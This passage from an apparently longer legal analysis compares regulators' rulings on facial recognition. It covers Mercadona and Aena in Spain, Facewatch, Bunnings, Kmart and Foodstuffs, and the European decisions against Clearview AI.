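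The authority rejected this and found that none of the grounds in Article 9 covered the system. Simón Castellano and Dorado Ferrer (2022), in *Límites y garantías constitucionales frente a la identificación biométrica*, agree with the result, reasoning that the GDPR ties the public-interest basis to powers that the law confers on a controller. A statute would therefore have to name both the interest and the body that may pursue it, and a general duty to cooperate with the courts names neither. Spain's Constitutional Court had already criticized the legislature in 2019 for using "public interest" as a kind of wildcard when it allowed the processing of data on citizens' political opinions.

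Simón Castellano and Dorado Ferrer are more critical of the AEPD's earlier doctrine. The authority had long treated public interest as the legal basis for ordinary video surveillance, even when the controller was a phone shop or the owner of a private garage. The two authors call this aberrant, since such owners are protecting their own property, and they suspect that Mercadona's lawyers took their unpromising argument from it. They think legitimate interests would have been easier to defend. That basis would have helped only with Article 6. Article 9 has no exception for legitimate interests, so the ban would have remained.

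The AEPD also decided that Mercadona's system processed the data of every shopper, because the software had to create and compare a template for each person before it could tell whether they were on the list. It made no difference that this took less than a second. Mercadona had thought the system processed the data of convicted offenders. A retailer therefore needs a valid ground for the people on the list and another for everyone else who walks past the camera. According to Simón Castellano and Dorado Ferrer, Mercadona never considered what the second ground might be. Most shop systems that search a crowd for a few faces would fail for the same reason.

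The authority found that the system collected more data than its purpose required, in breach of the principle of data minimisation. The objection is easy to understand, since the company scanned everyone in 48 shops to enforce orders against a few individuals. Mercadona's best reply was that cashiers cannot memorise the faces of everyone the courts have banned, and an unenforceable ban does little to protect an employee whom the banned person has assaulted. In the Skellefteå case, the Swedish authority had not named the less intrusive methods it had in mind. The same omission matters more here, because the purpose was more serious than a roll call. Even if Mercadona had shown that the system was proportionate, it would still have lacked a statute authorising it.

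False matches raised a further difficulty, because Mercadona was the controller but the police were to act on the alert. Simón Castellano and Dorado Ferrer ask to whom a wrongly identified person should complain. They note that the rules on automated decisions allow exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and consent, but that none of these applied to Mercadona.

The company's impact assessment was incomplete because it ignored the risks to employees. A customer passes the camera twice a week, perhaps, while a cashier does so every working day and cannot choose another supermarket without changing jobs. Mercadona had also begun the pilot without consulting the authority in advance. The AEPD attached little money to the assessment, though, as the breakdown in GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Mercadona S.A* makes clear:

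| Breach | Fine |
|---|---|
| No legal basis and no exception to the ban (Articles 6 and 9) | €2,000,000 |
| More data than necessary (Article 5) | €500,000 |
| No data protection by design (Article 25) | €500,000 |
| Poor information to customers (Articles 12 and 13) | €100,000 |
| Deficient impact assessment (Article 35) | €50,000 |
| Total | €3,150,000 |

Almost two thirds of the fine was for having no legal ground, so, as in Skellefteå, better paperwork would not have made the pilot lawful.

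### What the early payment did to the decision

Mercadona paid €2.52 million after the standard 20% reduction for voluntary payment, worth €630,000, according to MLex's *Mercadona pays EUR2.52 million fine for breaching GDPR in Spain* (2021). Spain's general law on administrative procedure offers this discount to those who pay before the authority issues its final decision, and a second discount of the same size to those who accept responsibility. Supera, a gym chain, later received both. The AEPD had set three fines totalling €160,000 over a system that made face recognition the only way into its gyms, and the chain paid €96,000, according to El Cronista's *Multan con más de 90.000 euros a una cadena de gimnasios*. Mercadona received only one 20% discount, which suggests that it paid without admitting a breach.

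In return, the payer gives up any appeal within the administration. It can still challenge the AEPD's decision before the Audiencia Nacional, a national court in Madrid, but a company that has just paid to close a case has little reason to reopen it. Mercadona had already removed its cameras, so a victory would have recovered the money and generated more headlines about scanned children. Other retailers would have benefited most, without paying any of the legal costs. No court appears to have examined the fine.

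Early payment can also mean that the authority's reasoning meets little opposition. The AEPD's *Resolución de terminación del procedimiento por pago voluntario* (2022), which closed an unrelated case about a video on Twitter, reproduces the order that opened the proceedings. The Mercadona decision may have the same form, which would explain why Simón Castellano and Dorado Ferrer date it to the spring while others date it to late July. If so, its legal reasoning is essentially a statement of charges, written before the AEPD had to answer a full defence.

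The reasoning may still be right, and the Barcelona order independently supports it on the most important point, the need for a statute. The decision is only one authority's view, which nobody contested to the end, on the size of the fine, the assessment, and the treatment of people who pass the camera without a match.

Discounts on fines also affect which questions reach a court. A company that has abandoned its system will usually take the discount, while one that wants to keep using it has a reason to appeal. The Skellefteå school board wanted to keep its cameras and appealed twice. Failed pilots are common when a technology is new, and cases about them tend to end in payment, so the earliest interpretations of the law are the least likely to come before a judge.

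Sellers of the technology also interpreted the decision without waiting for a court. Veridas argued that the decision did not concern products like its dasGate face-recognition terminal, because the terminal identifies only people who choose to stand in front of it. Biometric Update's *Informed consent key to compliant retail facial recognition deployments* reports the company's view that such a system can satisfy the AEPD. This reading suits Veridas commercially, but it rests on a real difference, since Mercadona's customers could not avoid the camera. The decision left open whether an opt-in system might be lawful.

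### New guidance before the next large case

The AEPD partly closed that gap through guidance. In its 2020 report, it had taken the view that one-to-one verification generally fell outside the ban in Article 9. In November 2023, it published a guide on biometric attendance control at work, in which it followed the EDPB and treated both verification and identification as processing of sensitive data. A port authority that had recorded working hours by fingerprint since 2009 and by face since 2021 reviewed its system after the guide appeared, according to an AEPD file. A company that took over Iberia's ground-handling staff in 2024 instead argued, according to another AEPD file, that the AEPD had accepted biometric clocking-in at Iberia before the guide.

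These employers were reacting to the guide. They could have correctly concluded that the Mercadona decision concerned a different technique. A guide reaches every employer in the country and can change the authority's position in a few pages, which would have been hard to do in a decision about one supermarket chain.

France's data protection authority asked the EDPB whether airport operators and airlines could use face recognition to speed up passenger flow under the GDPR's rules on storage, security and data protection by design. In its opinion, adopted on 23 May 2024, the EDPB (2024) accepted systems in which each passenger holds their own face template, for example on a phone, or holds the only key to an encrypted copy. It rejected central databases controlled by the airport or airline, even for passengers who had volunteered.

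### Aena's boarding gates

Aena, the airport operator 51% owned by the Spanish state, had chosen a central database. According to Biometric Update's *Spanish airport operator Aena fined $11M over biometric boarding program*, Aena began pilots with airlines and technology suppliers at Menorca, Barcelona and Madrid in 2019 and registered more than 62,000 users. The program eventually involved eight airports. Passengers who signed up could pass security, drop their bags and board by showing their face. The system searched for each face among all enrolled passengers, so it used one-to-many identification, as Mercadona's had.

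Fundación Éticas, a Barcelona non-profit, and a person the AEPD has not publicly named both complained to the authority. Aena halted the programme in June 2024 and told the AEPD that it had blocked and deleted the data. The AEPD fined Aena €10,043,002 on 6 November 2025, the date given in GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Aena, S.M.E., S.A*. The law firm CMS calls this the largest fine in Spain to date, just above the €10 million Google had received.

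The AEPD fined Aena only for breaching Article 35, the duty to carry out an impact assessment, and not for breaching Article 9. The single infringement is listed in a March notice in the official gazette, where the AEPD has to publish fines above €1 million (BOE, 2026). The fine was about 200 times the €50,000 the AEPD had fined Mercadona under Article 35, although Mercadona's turnover is several times larger. The assessment was a minor part of the Mercadona case, which was mainly about an unlawful system, but it was the only basis for Aena's fine.

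Aena had documents that it called impact assessments, so the dispute is about what such a document must contain. The AEPD considered that Aena had not justified the need for biometrics (TodoAlicante, 2025) or properly compared the system with less intrusive options such as QR codes, digital boarding passes and document scanners. It also criticised the central storage of templates, vague retention periods, and poor records of consent. According to The Spanish Eye's *Spain suspends biometric processing inside all major airports* (2025), Aena acknowledged on 23 January 2020 that the projects were high-risk and consulted the AEPD twice during the pilots, but did not correct the shortcomings.

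On this reading, Article 35 lets the authority examine whether a system is necessary at all, because an assessment that does not demonstrate necessity is invalid. The authority can then record its finding as a defect in the assessment, without deciding whether passengers' consent was valid. But others cannot tell from the fine whether an airport that wrote a better assessment could lawfully run the same gates.

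Aena (2025) replied on 25 November that the sanction was based on a supposed breach of a formal obligation and that it had completed its assessments before each programme began. It added that passengers had taken part voluntarily and with informed consent, that no data had leaked, and that the fine was disproportionate. Aena said it would go to court and hoped to restart the programme as soon as possible.

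An earlier information request weakens the claim about timing. In August 2022, someone asked Aena for the impact assessment of the face-recognition system it was then introducing. Aena refused on 7 September because the document was still being prepared, according to *Resolución reclamación art. 24 LTAIBG* (2023), a ruling by Spain's transparency council, the Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno. Aena may have had separate assessments for the earlier pilots, which would reconcile the two statements.

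Aena's argument about consent is stronger than any Mercadona could make, because passengers chose to enrol and those who did not could show their documents as before. But Aena needed an adequate assessment whether or not passengers consented, so the argument does not answer the charge, though it matters for the future of the programme. The AEPD also ordered Aena to suspend all biometric processing until it has a valid assessment. Aena had already stopped seventeen months earlier, so the order mainly sets a condition for starting again.

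Unlike Mercadona, Aena did not take the discount, which would have saved it about €2 million. No judgment on its appeal has appeared so far. The judgment will probably concern what an impact assessment must contain, and it may leave the authority's reading of Article 9 in the Mercadona case unchanged. In its 2026 *Resolución sobre solicitud de acceso a la información pública*, the AEPD refused to release the case file after Aena objected on grounds of airport security and commercial confidentiality. The agency referred the applicant to the published decision.

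### Did the supermarket case lead to the airport case?

There is little evidence linking the Aena decision to the Mercadona case. Press and law-firm accounts of the decision do not mention the case. The decision runs to more than ninety pages and may cite Mercadona in passing, but the AEPD visibly relied on the EDPB. In a passage that Biometric Update quotes, the AEPD invoked the EDPB's view that airports can move passengers through faster by less intrusive means, and that the harm from a breach of a central database seems to outweigh the benefit. That reasoning comes from the EDPB's 2024 opinion, and the Mercadona case raised no comparable issue.

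The dates also support this. Aena's pilots began before Mercadona's, and it was still introducing face recognition in 2022, a year after the supermarket was fined. It stopped within weeks of the EDPB's opinion, though it has not publicly credited the opinion for that decision. Aena, a large company with its own lawyers, evidently did not regard the Mercadona fine as a reason to stop. It had some justification, since its own passengers had opted in.

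The AEPD has since become more precise about necessity, publishing a guide on biometric access control on 3 December 2026 (AEPD, 2026). According to El Derecho's *La AEPD publica una nueva guía sobre el tratamiento de datos biométricos* (2026), the AEPD now holds that a biometric system is not unnecessary just because a card or code exists. The controller has to check and document whether a less intrusive alternative would achieve the same purpose equally well. Explicit consent can suffice where people have a real alternative, which need not be identical. In some sectors, the legislature has to act first.

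A gym that offers a card reader as an alternative to its face scanner is in a better position under this guide than it seemed to be after the 2023 one. The guide does little to help a supermarket in Mercadona's position, because customers can avoid the camera only by staying outside and Spain still has no law that would let a retailer scan them.

### The same camera under British law

Retailers elsewhere have also used facial recognition on shoppers. The case against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, ended in a settlement. Regulators in three other countries, all with laws outside the EU's system, have ruled on the practice, and most were more willing than the AEPD to accept that a shop may scan everyone.

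Facewatch, a British company, supplies shops with cameras that compare customers with a watchlist of suspected offenders. Southern Co-op, a regional chain, used it in 35 shops. The campaign group Big Brother Watch complained to the ICO in July 2022. In March 2023 the ICO concluded that Facewatch had a legitimate purpose in detecting and preventing crime, and said it would take no further action. Facewatch had by then agreed to focus on repeat offenders and serious offences, to appoint a data protection officer, and to keep vulnerable people off the list.

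The UK GDPR contains the same Article 9 ban as the EU's, but the Data Protection Act 2018 explains the difference. In it, Parliament listed situations that count as substantial public interest. One is processing that is necessary to prevent or detect unlawful acts, where asking for consent would defeat the purpose. Private companies can invoke this provision. The Barcelona court had looked for a similar one in Spanish law and found none.

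The contrast is sharper because Mercadona's list was arguably the fairer one. It contained people with a final conviction and a court order, whereas a shop that uses Facewatch can add somebody because its own staff suspect them, before any judge has considered the matter. Mercadona's list still failed because no statute authorised it, while Facewatch's passed after some adjustments. The ICO's conclusion closed an investigation into only one supplier, so a retailer with a less careful system could not safely rely on it.

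### Bunnings and Kmart in Australia

Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, used facial recognition between November 2018 and 2021. InDaily's *Bunnings hails landmark victory over use of facial tech* (2026) counts 63 shops in Victoria and New South Wales, while the regulator counts 62. Gilbert + Tobin's *Administrative Review Tribunal upholds Bunnings' use of facial recognition technology* explains that the system compared people in security footage with a database of people the company considered high-risk. It scanned hundreds of thousands of customers.

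In November 2024 the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, found that Bunnings had broken the Privacy Act. Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* lists five of her findings: customers had not consented, signs were unclear or missing, staff had not been properly trained, the company had no clear written policy, and scanning everyone went beyond the minimum needed against organised crime and threatening behaviour. Kind accepted that the technology could reduce violence and theft.

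Unlike Mercadona, Bunnings asked an independent body to review the decision. On 4 February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal overturned the central finding. Australian law generally requires an organisation to get consent before it collects sensitive information, but makes an exception for a "permitted general situation". One is where an organisation has reason to suspect unlawful activity connected with its business and reasonably believes it must collect the information to respond. The tribunal held that face recognition was a suitable and effective response to crime by repeat offenders, according to Bright Law's *Case note*.

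This test partly explains the difference from Spain, because an Australian company can invoke the exception on its own reasonable belief, if the evidence supports it, without a separate statute authorising face recognition. The tribunal did agree with the AEPD that privacy law covers even a momentary scan of an innocent customer. It would not have needed to apply the exception to Bunnings if the company had collected nothing from people who matched nobody.

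The rest of the difference comes from the facts. LSJ's *When is facial recognition technology lawful?*, an article in the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, explains that the tribunal applied the Commissioner's framework but reached a different result. National Law Review's *Mixed Blessings* (2026) attributes that result to the serious threats that staff and customers faced in the shops. A retailer whose shops faced less serious threats would have a weaker case.

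Both sides could present the ruling as a success. The OAIC, the Commissioner's office, emphasised that the tribunal had upheld the breaches of the rules on openness and on notifying customers. The tribunal also upheld the finding that Bunnings should have carried out a "formal, structured and documented" assessment of the risks, but it overturned the finding that the cameras were excessive. A reviewing body has little room to disagree about whether an assessment exists, whereas its view of proportionality depends on how it weighs the violence in the shops.

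Klimt, Brown and Suzuki (2026), in *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology*, expected the ruling to influence other businesses and noted that the regulator had not ruled out an appeal of its own. In OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, the Commissioner maintained that the technology must meet a high bar. The regulator, which had lost on its main point, then rewrote its guidance for shops to reflect the tribunal's findings (OAIC, *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*). Nobody has had a similar opportunity to correct the AEPD's reasoning on Mercadona, whether or not it needs correcting.

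In September 2025, between the two Bunnings rulings, the Commissioner ruled on Kmart, a discount department store chain. From June 2020 to July 2022, Kmart had scanned the faces of everyone who entered 28 of its shops, and everyone at the returns counters, to catch people making fraudulent refund claims. The Commissioner rejected its reliance on the same exception. She found that the system was of limited use against refund fraud, that Kmart had less intrusive options, and that intruding on so many customers' privacy was disproportionate.

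The tribunal's later ruling on Bunnings does not necessarily undermine this decision, because the purposes differ. A refund fraudster costs the company money, and staff can ask for a receipt or identification at the counter. Staff cannot use those checks to learn at the door that a violent customer has come back. If the Commissioner's framework is sound, as the tribunal thought, the two results are compatible.

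### The Foodstuffs trial in New Zealand

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket co-operative, tested facial recognition in 25 shops from February to September 2024. The Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, had followed the plans, and he opened an inquiry as the trial began so that his office could observe the system in use. He reported in June 2025 that the trial complied with the Privacy Act.

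The safeguards were decisive. The shops used the system only against serious harmful behaviour such as violence, and deleted almost all scans within a minute. They did not share watchlists with each other or put children or vulnerable people on them. Two trained staff members had to confirm each match. During the trial, the cameras made about 226 million scans, many of the same people, and produced 1,742 alerts, about one for every 130,000 scans. Staff confirmed 1,208 of the alerts. An independent evaluation estimated that serious harmful behaviour fell by 16%.

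During the trial, staff at a supermarket in Rotorua wrongly identified a Māori woman as a banned customer, an error that does not show in the figures. Foodstuffs later raised the match threshold. The Commissioner warned other retailers against treating his report as general permission.

Unlike Article 9, New Zealand's Privacy Act has no general ban on using sensitive data. It requires collection to be necessary for a lawful purpose and not unreasonably intrusive, and a regulator can assess both using evidence of how much violence a camera prevents. In Spain the 16% figure would not have mattered, because the AEPD and the Barcelona court would have required a statute anyway. A Mercadona pilot with the same safeguards and results would probably still have failed.

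The Commissioner issued a Biometric Processing Privacy Code in August 2025, two months after his report, and it took effect that November. His office had been consulting on a code before the trial ended, so the Foodstuffs inquiry did not prompt it. Under the code, organisations must weigh a biometric system's benefits against its privacy risks and put safeguards in place before they use it. The inquiry had applied a similar test to one co-operative's 25 shops.

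## Clearview AI: parallel decisions in Europe against one startup

Clearview AI, a young company from New York, collected photos of faces from the internet, mostly of people who had no idea that it existed. The New York Times revealed its practices in January 2020. Between 2021 and 2024, data protection authorities in eight European countries took action against the company or its customers, mostly over the same facts and the same articles of the GDPR. The case is therefore a good test of whether authorities follow one another or reach similar decisions because they apply the same law.

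### How the search works

Clearview's software copies photographs from social networks, company websites and other public pages, and stores each one with its web address. It computes a template from every face. A customer, typically a police officer, uploads a picture of an unknown person. The software computes a template from that picture, compares it with the stored ones and returns the closest matches, with links to the pages they came from. According to noyb, an Austrian privacy group, the results also include page titles and other metadata. A still from a security camera can therefore lead to a person's name through a social media profile or an employer's staff page.

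Clearview's software does one-to-many identification, as in Mercadona's shops, but it searches everyone whose face Clearview has found online rather than a short list of banned people. That includes people who appear only in pictures posted by others.

### One man's template in Hamburg

Matthias Marx, a member of the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, asked Clearview for his data two days after the newspaper's report. He sent a photo of his face so that the company could search for him. Clearview also asked for an official identity document, which he did not supply, but it still sent him the results, two photographs of himself. In February 2020 it confirmed that it had deleted the search photo. In May it sent him new results he had not requested, including eight pictures of other people. EDRi's *How to Reclaim Your Face From Clearview AI* (2021), an account by the Chaos Computer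 Club and noyb, concludes that the company had apparently kept the photo.

Germany has a data protection authority in each federal state. Marx complained to Hamburg's authority (HmbBfDI), which at first rejected the complaint because it thought the GDPR did not apply. After further submissions it took up the case and sent Clearview questions in March and May. The company gave vague answers and denied that EU law covered it. In August the authority formally ordered it to answer 17 sets of questions, with a penalty of €10,000 for each set left unanswered. Johannes Caspar, the head of the authority, said in its press release *Auskunftsheranziehungsbescheid gegen Clearview AI erlassen* (2020) that he expected Clearview to answer or at least to appeal, so that a court could rule. Clearview answered in September, which removed the chance of a ruling.

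On 27 January 2021 the authority sent the letter that became known as the Hamburg order. The letter was a hearing, the step at which a German authority lets a party comment before it issues an order. In it, HmbBfDI (2021) asked Clearview to delete the "hash value", its term for the template of Marx's face, by 12 February. EPIC's *Hamburg DPA Deems Clearview AI’s Biometric Photo database Illegal* (2021), a news item from an American privacy organisation, reported instead that the authority had ruled the database illegal and ordered a partial deletion. noyb's *Clearview AI deemed illegal in the EU, but only partial deletion ordered* (2021) made clear in its text that the finding was preliminary.

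HmbBfDI apparently never issued a binding order. The contents and index of its annual report for 2021, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2021* (2022), list no case against Clearview. noyb's log of the proceedings ends on 20 December 2022 with a decision to take no further supervisory measures, and does not record whether Clearview deleted the template.

The letter nevertheless contains a detailed answer to the question on which all the later cases depended, whether the GDPR covers a company with no office in the EU. Under Article 3 it does if the company's processing is related to monitoring the behaviour of people in the EU. Clearview argued that it monitored nobody over time and offered only a "snapshot" of pictures available online. The authority replied that Clearview was storing material over a period and that this material showed what Marx had been doing, because his results included an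 archive photo dated 28 November 2012 with a caption that described students. It also argued that the company's purpose was to identify people, and that its links made it possible to build a profile of anyone in the database.

The caption is weak evidence of monitoring, since almost any photograph shows its subject doing something. HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2020* (2021) argues more convincingly that Article 3 requires only a connection with monitoring, so the authority could also consider what customers do with the results. An officer who follows the links learns where a person has appeared in private and at work. If this reading is correct, Clearview cannot avoid the GDPR by leaving the monitoring to its customers. The authority had earlier made the weaker argument that the company tracked its customers' employees with cookies, but the January letter does not rely on it.

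The authority's reasoning on Article 9 was short. The template was biometric data, Marx had not consented to it, and the authority saw no other exception. In the annual report, the authority accepts that a profile picture can count as data that a person has manifestly made public, which is one of the exceptions. But Clearview made the template later, by a separate technical process, and in the authority's view that step requires consent. Otherwise, a person who puts a portrait on a company website would also be publishing a means of recognising them in the street.

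Hamburg's authority asked Clearview to delete only Marx's face template, not his photographs or anyone else's template. noyb had argued for an order that protected everyone in Europe, and it objected that people would now have to complain one by one. The authority had already made the same distinction between images and templates when it ordered the city's police to delete face templates made from footage of the riots around the 2017 G20 summit, but not the footage itself. The police had won that case in the administrative court, which may have made the authority more cautious about Clearview's much larger database in New York.

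### The Swedish police and a free app

In Sweden, the data protection authority, IMY, investigated a customer, the police, instead of the company. It opened the investigation in February 2020 after press reports that Swedish law enforcement might have used Clearview. The police confirmed that a few employees had done so without authorisation between autumn 2019 and 3 March 2020. Six worked in the National Operations Department, and five of them had used the app in live cases, including to identify victims of suspected child sexual abuse and unknown people during surveillance of organised crime. Staff in the southern region had used it in child abuse investigations and tried it on pictures from an internal intelligence portal.

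Because the GDPR does not apply to criminal investigations by the police, IMY applied the Swedish Criminal Data Act, which implements a separate EU directive on data protection in law enforcement. The Act allows the police to process biometric data only if this is absolutely necessary for the purpose. On 10 February 2021 IMY fined the Police Authority SEK 2.5 million (about €250,000), a quarter of the maximum. It found that the police had processed biometric data unlawfully, lacked sufficient organisational measures to keep staff within the law, and had not carried out an impact assessment. It ordered them to train their staff, to inform, where secrecy rules allowed, the people whose pictures they had uploaded, and to try to have Clearview erase the uploaded data. This last task was difficult because the police could not say what had happened to the data.

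The police appealed against the fine but not the orders. They argued that a handful of their roughly 33,000 employees had tried a free app without telling their managers, and that nobody could expect every employee to get everything right. Förvaltningsrätten i Stockholm, the city's administrative court, dismissed the appeal on 30 September 2021. It agreed with IMY that the police were the controller even though they had neither supplied nor approved the app. By then the police had produced internal guidelines that IMY had not seen. The court found nothing specific in them about biometric data or face recognition, and the guidelines referred to a data protection act that Sweden had repealed.

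The court was more cautious than IMY on necessity. IMY had written that police use of a service that compares people with masses of unfiltered data from the open internet can probably never meet the strict necessity test. The police objected that a biometric comparison may be absolutely necessary in a particular child abuse case. The judges did not decide that question. They held that nobody could conclude these searches had been necessary, because the police had made no legal assessment beforehand and knew little about how the app handled the data. The judgment therefore leaves more room than IMY's decision for a police force that documents its reasons in advance.

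### The complaints of May 2021

In May 2021 noyb, Privacy International, the Hermes Center in Italy and Homo Digitalis in Greece filed coordinated complaints with the French, British, Italian, Austrian and Greek authorities, according to *Greek DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros for GDPR violations*. The groups hoped for a unified response, as Meyer (2021) reported in Fortune. Clearview dismissed the access requests behind the complaints as containing only publicly available information. Meyer also quoted its statement that it had never had contracts with EU customers. That is compatible with the Swedish case, in which the police had used a free app. It was also irrelevant to the monitoring rule, which depends on whose behaviour is involved, not on where the customers are.

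The groups could not obtain a single decision under the GDPR. The lead-authority procedure applies only to companies with an establishment in the EU, and Clearview had none. Each authority therefore decided alone and only for its own territory. Article 27 requires a company like Clearview to appoint a representative in the EU, but a representative is a point of contact, and appointing one does not create a lead authority.

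This arrangement helped enforcement because Clearview received a separate fine in each country, whereas a single lead authority would probably have imposed one fine for all of them. But the process was slow. The first EU fine came nine months after the complaints and the latest more than three years after them, for essentially the same practice.

### Four fines and a finding without one

The table lists the five decisions in the EU against the company itself. The ICO in Britain also fined Clearview, which challenged that decision in court.

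| Country | Date | Fine | GDPR articles breached | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | €20 million | 5, 6, 9, 12 to 15, 27 | Stop, erase data, appoint a representative |
| Greece | 13 July 2022 | €20 million | 5, 6, 9, 12, 14, 15, 27 | Stop, delete data |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | 6, 15 and 17, among others | Stop, delete data |
| Austria | 10 May 2023 | None | 5, 6, 9, 27 | Erase the complainant's data, appoint a representative |
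| Netherlands | September 2024 | About €30 million | 6, 9 and 15, among others | Stop the infringements |

Articles 12 to 15 cover the information that people must receive and their right of access to their data, and Article 17 covers erasure.

The Italian decision, Garante's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Clearview AI* (2022), was the broadest. EDRi's *Italian DPA fines Clearview AI for illegally monitoring and processing biometric data* traces it to the Hermes Center's complaint, complaints from individuals and investigations that followed the revelations of 2020. Enforcement Tracker lists three breaches of Article 5, which concern lawfulness and transparency, purpose limitation, and storage limitation. Purpose limitation bars a controller from collecting data for one purpose and reusing them for an incompatible one. Someone who posts a wedding photo for friends does not expect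 it to become reference material for police searches. This objection applies to the photograph itself, even before anyone computes a template from it, so the Italian reasoning went further than Hamburg's. EDPB's *Facial recognition* summarises the orders, which cover ordinary as well as biometric data about people in Italy.

The Greek case began with Marina Zacharopoulou, who was dissatisfied with Clearview's answer to her access request. Homo Digitalis complained to the Hellenic DPA on her behalf and also asked it to examine the company's practices as a whole (*Imposition of fine on Clearview AI, Inc*, 2022). The authority did so, then fined Clearview, prohibited it from collecting and processing data on people in Greece by face recognition, and ordered it to delete the data it already had. The authority had never imposed a higher fine, according to Homo Digitalis (2022).

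The French CNIL attached a daily penalty to its order and in 2023 demanded a further €5.2 million because Clearview had not shown that it had complied. The Dutch authority, which the four groups had not approached, investigated on its own initiative. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Dutch authority's reason for the fine was "illegal data collection for facial recognition".

Austria's authority, which had received one of the coordinated complaints, found that Clearview had infringed the same central articles. *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (EDPB, 2023) reports that the authority imposed no fine and ordered the erasure of only the complainant's data. This outcome was closer to what Hamburg had proposed than to the Greek decision, which imposed a €20 million fine.

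### Agreement without much evidence of influence

IMY's main conclusions cannot come from Hamburg's letter, although the two documents were issued only two weeks apart and both concerned Clearview and biometric data. IMY had told the police which breaches it was considering on 14 December 2020, six weeks before the letter. The legal reasoning in Hamburg's letter cites a German commentary on the GDPR and no decision by another authority. IMY's decision refers to Swedish preparatory works, judgments of the EU's Court of Justice and a letter from the EDPB answering questions about Clearview from members of the European Parliament. If the two authorities drew on anything in common besides the wording of the law, it was more likely the EDPB's letter than each other's work.

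The Italian and Greek decisions look more like copies. The Greek one came five months later, imposed the same fine and found breaches of nearly the same articles. EDPB's *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros* lists the principles of lawfulness and transparency together with Articles 6, 9, 12, 14, 15 and 27, all of which the Italian decision also lists. However, the two authorities had received complaints from the same alliance about the same conduct, so their findings could overlap even if neither had read the other's decision. Any authority would also notice at once that Clearview had no EU representative, which is the Article 27 breach.

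The identical fines of €20 million are also weak evidence that the authorities influenced one another. That sum was probably the most the GDPR allowed for a startup of Clearview's size, so three authorities that each wanted the maximum fine would have arrived at it independently. The Dutch total is higher, presumably because the authority fined several infringements separately.

Hamburg probably influenced later cases more through the complainants than through the authorities. noyb had supported Marx since the spring of 2020, and a year's work had ended in a request to delete one template. Within four months, noyb and its partners had filed complaints in five countries, and the Greek complaint expressly asked for a review of the whole business. The groups may have planned this anyway, but the narrow result in Hamburg was a good reason to ask for more elsewhere and to avoid depending on one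 authority. The Chaos Computer Club and noyb wrote after Hamburg that Europeans now had a precedent to rely on. This was legally optimistic, because a preliminary letter does not bind even the company that receives it. The letter was more useful to complainants in practice, because it already contained answers to Clearview's objections.

### Public photographs and biometric use

The decisions agree that companies may not freely use a photograph in a face-recognition database just because anyone can see it online, which is the point that matters most to other companies. The Hamburg authority said this directly when it addressed the exception for public data. The Italian, Greek and Austrian authorities found breaches of both Articles 6 and 9 of the GDPR, even though Clearview insisted that its material was public. The European Commission has since taken the same position in its guidelines on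 the AI Act, which now bans untargeted scraping for such databases. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the guidelines state that people do not consent to inclusion in a face-recognition database by posting pictures of themselves on social media.

The authorities also agree that the GDPR applies to a scraper with no European office or customers, although the Hamburg authority first rejected Marx's complaint because it thought the GDPR did not. No EU court has confirmed this reading of Article 3 in Clearview's case, because outside Britain the company neither responded nor appealed. Mercadona also avoided a judgment, by paying its fine early.

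It is unclear how far an erasure order should extend. The Austrian authority protected one person and the Italian authority protected everyone in Italy, while noyb had wanted the Hamburg authority to protect everyone in the EU. A national order is also hard to carry out. Clearview cannot tell from a face template where the person lives, and a picture of a Milanese student may come from an American university's website. To find the people in Italy, Clearview would have to learn more about everyone else in its database. An order to stop the whole practice would avoid this problem, but in a case without a lead authority, a national authority can protect only people in its own territory.

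What the police may do is also unsettled. The fines on Clearview concern a company's duties under the GDPR, whereas an officer who uploads a picture falls under national laws like the Swedish one. IMY thought such a search could probably never be lawful, but the Stockholm court did not need to decide that. The strongest case for allowing one is a specific search for an abused child whom officers cannot identify in any other way. But the officer can make that search only because the company has already processed the faces of millions of people with no connection to the crime, so a test based only on the benefit of one search would leave out most of the intrusion.

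### Unpaid fines and a criminal complaint

The campaign Reclaim Your Face noted that Clearview had 60 days to pay or appeal after the Italian decision. According to noyb, it did neither in Italy or in the other EU countries that fined it. Briefly's *Clearview AI faces criminal heat for ignoring EU data fines*, reposted from The Register, reports noyb's claim that Clearview has paid none of the fines it received outside the UK. noyb puts the total from France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands at roughly €100 million. noyb is a campaign group and hardly neutral, but non-payment is consistent with Clearview's long-standing position that the GDPR does not apply to it.

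There is no good evidence of large-scale deletion either. Clearview's website did offer forms for requesting a copy of one's data or its deletion, so some people may have had their data deleted, though Marx's experience with his search photo suggests some caution about the company's confirmations. Meanwhile the database kept growing. Clearview claimed more than 3 billion images when Hamburg sent its letter, the EDPB reported more than 30 billion in May 2023, and by October 2025 the company claimed more than 60 billion. These figures are worldwide and partly serve as advertising, but they are hard to reconcile with Clearview winding down its collection in several large countries.

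The European authorities have little power to enforce their decisions because Clearview has no EU office and, by its own account, no EU customers. A French or Greek authority can fine a company in New York but cannot easily seize its assets there. An order to stop processing data is also hard to enforce because the servers and staff are out of the authorities' reach. In the United States, where courts can enforce rulings against the company, Clearview settled a class action.

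The Swedish case ended differently because the controller was a domestic public body. The police could not ignore IMY, but the fine did not cause their staff to stop using the app, because they had stopped within weeks of the first press reports, long before it was issued. The fine did give other Swedish agencies a reason to check which apps their employees were using, and the court's view that an employer is responsible even for tools it never approved applies well beyond Clearview. When a service's provider is out of reach, its users may be the only party an authority can effectively regulate.

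On 28 October 2025 noyb tried another approach and filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers. Article 84 of the GDPR allows member states to add their own penalties for breaches, as Austria did in section 63 of its Data Protection Act. According to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025), executives could face personal liability and possibly prison. noyb said criminal procedure also allows EU-wide measures and could cause problems for managers who travel to Europe. Its chairman, Max Schrems, compared the case with bicycle theft, for which he said countries already run cross-border proceedings.

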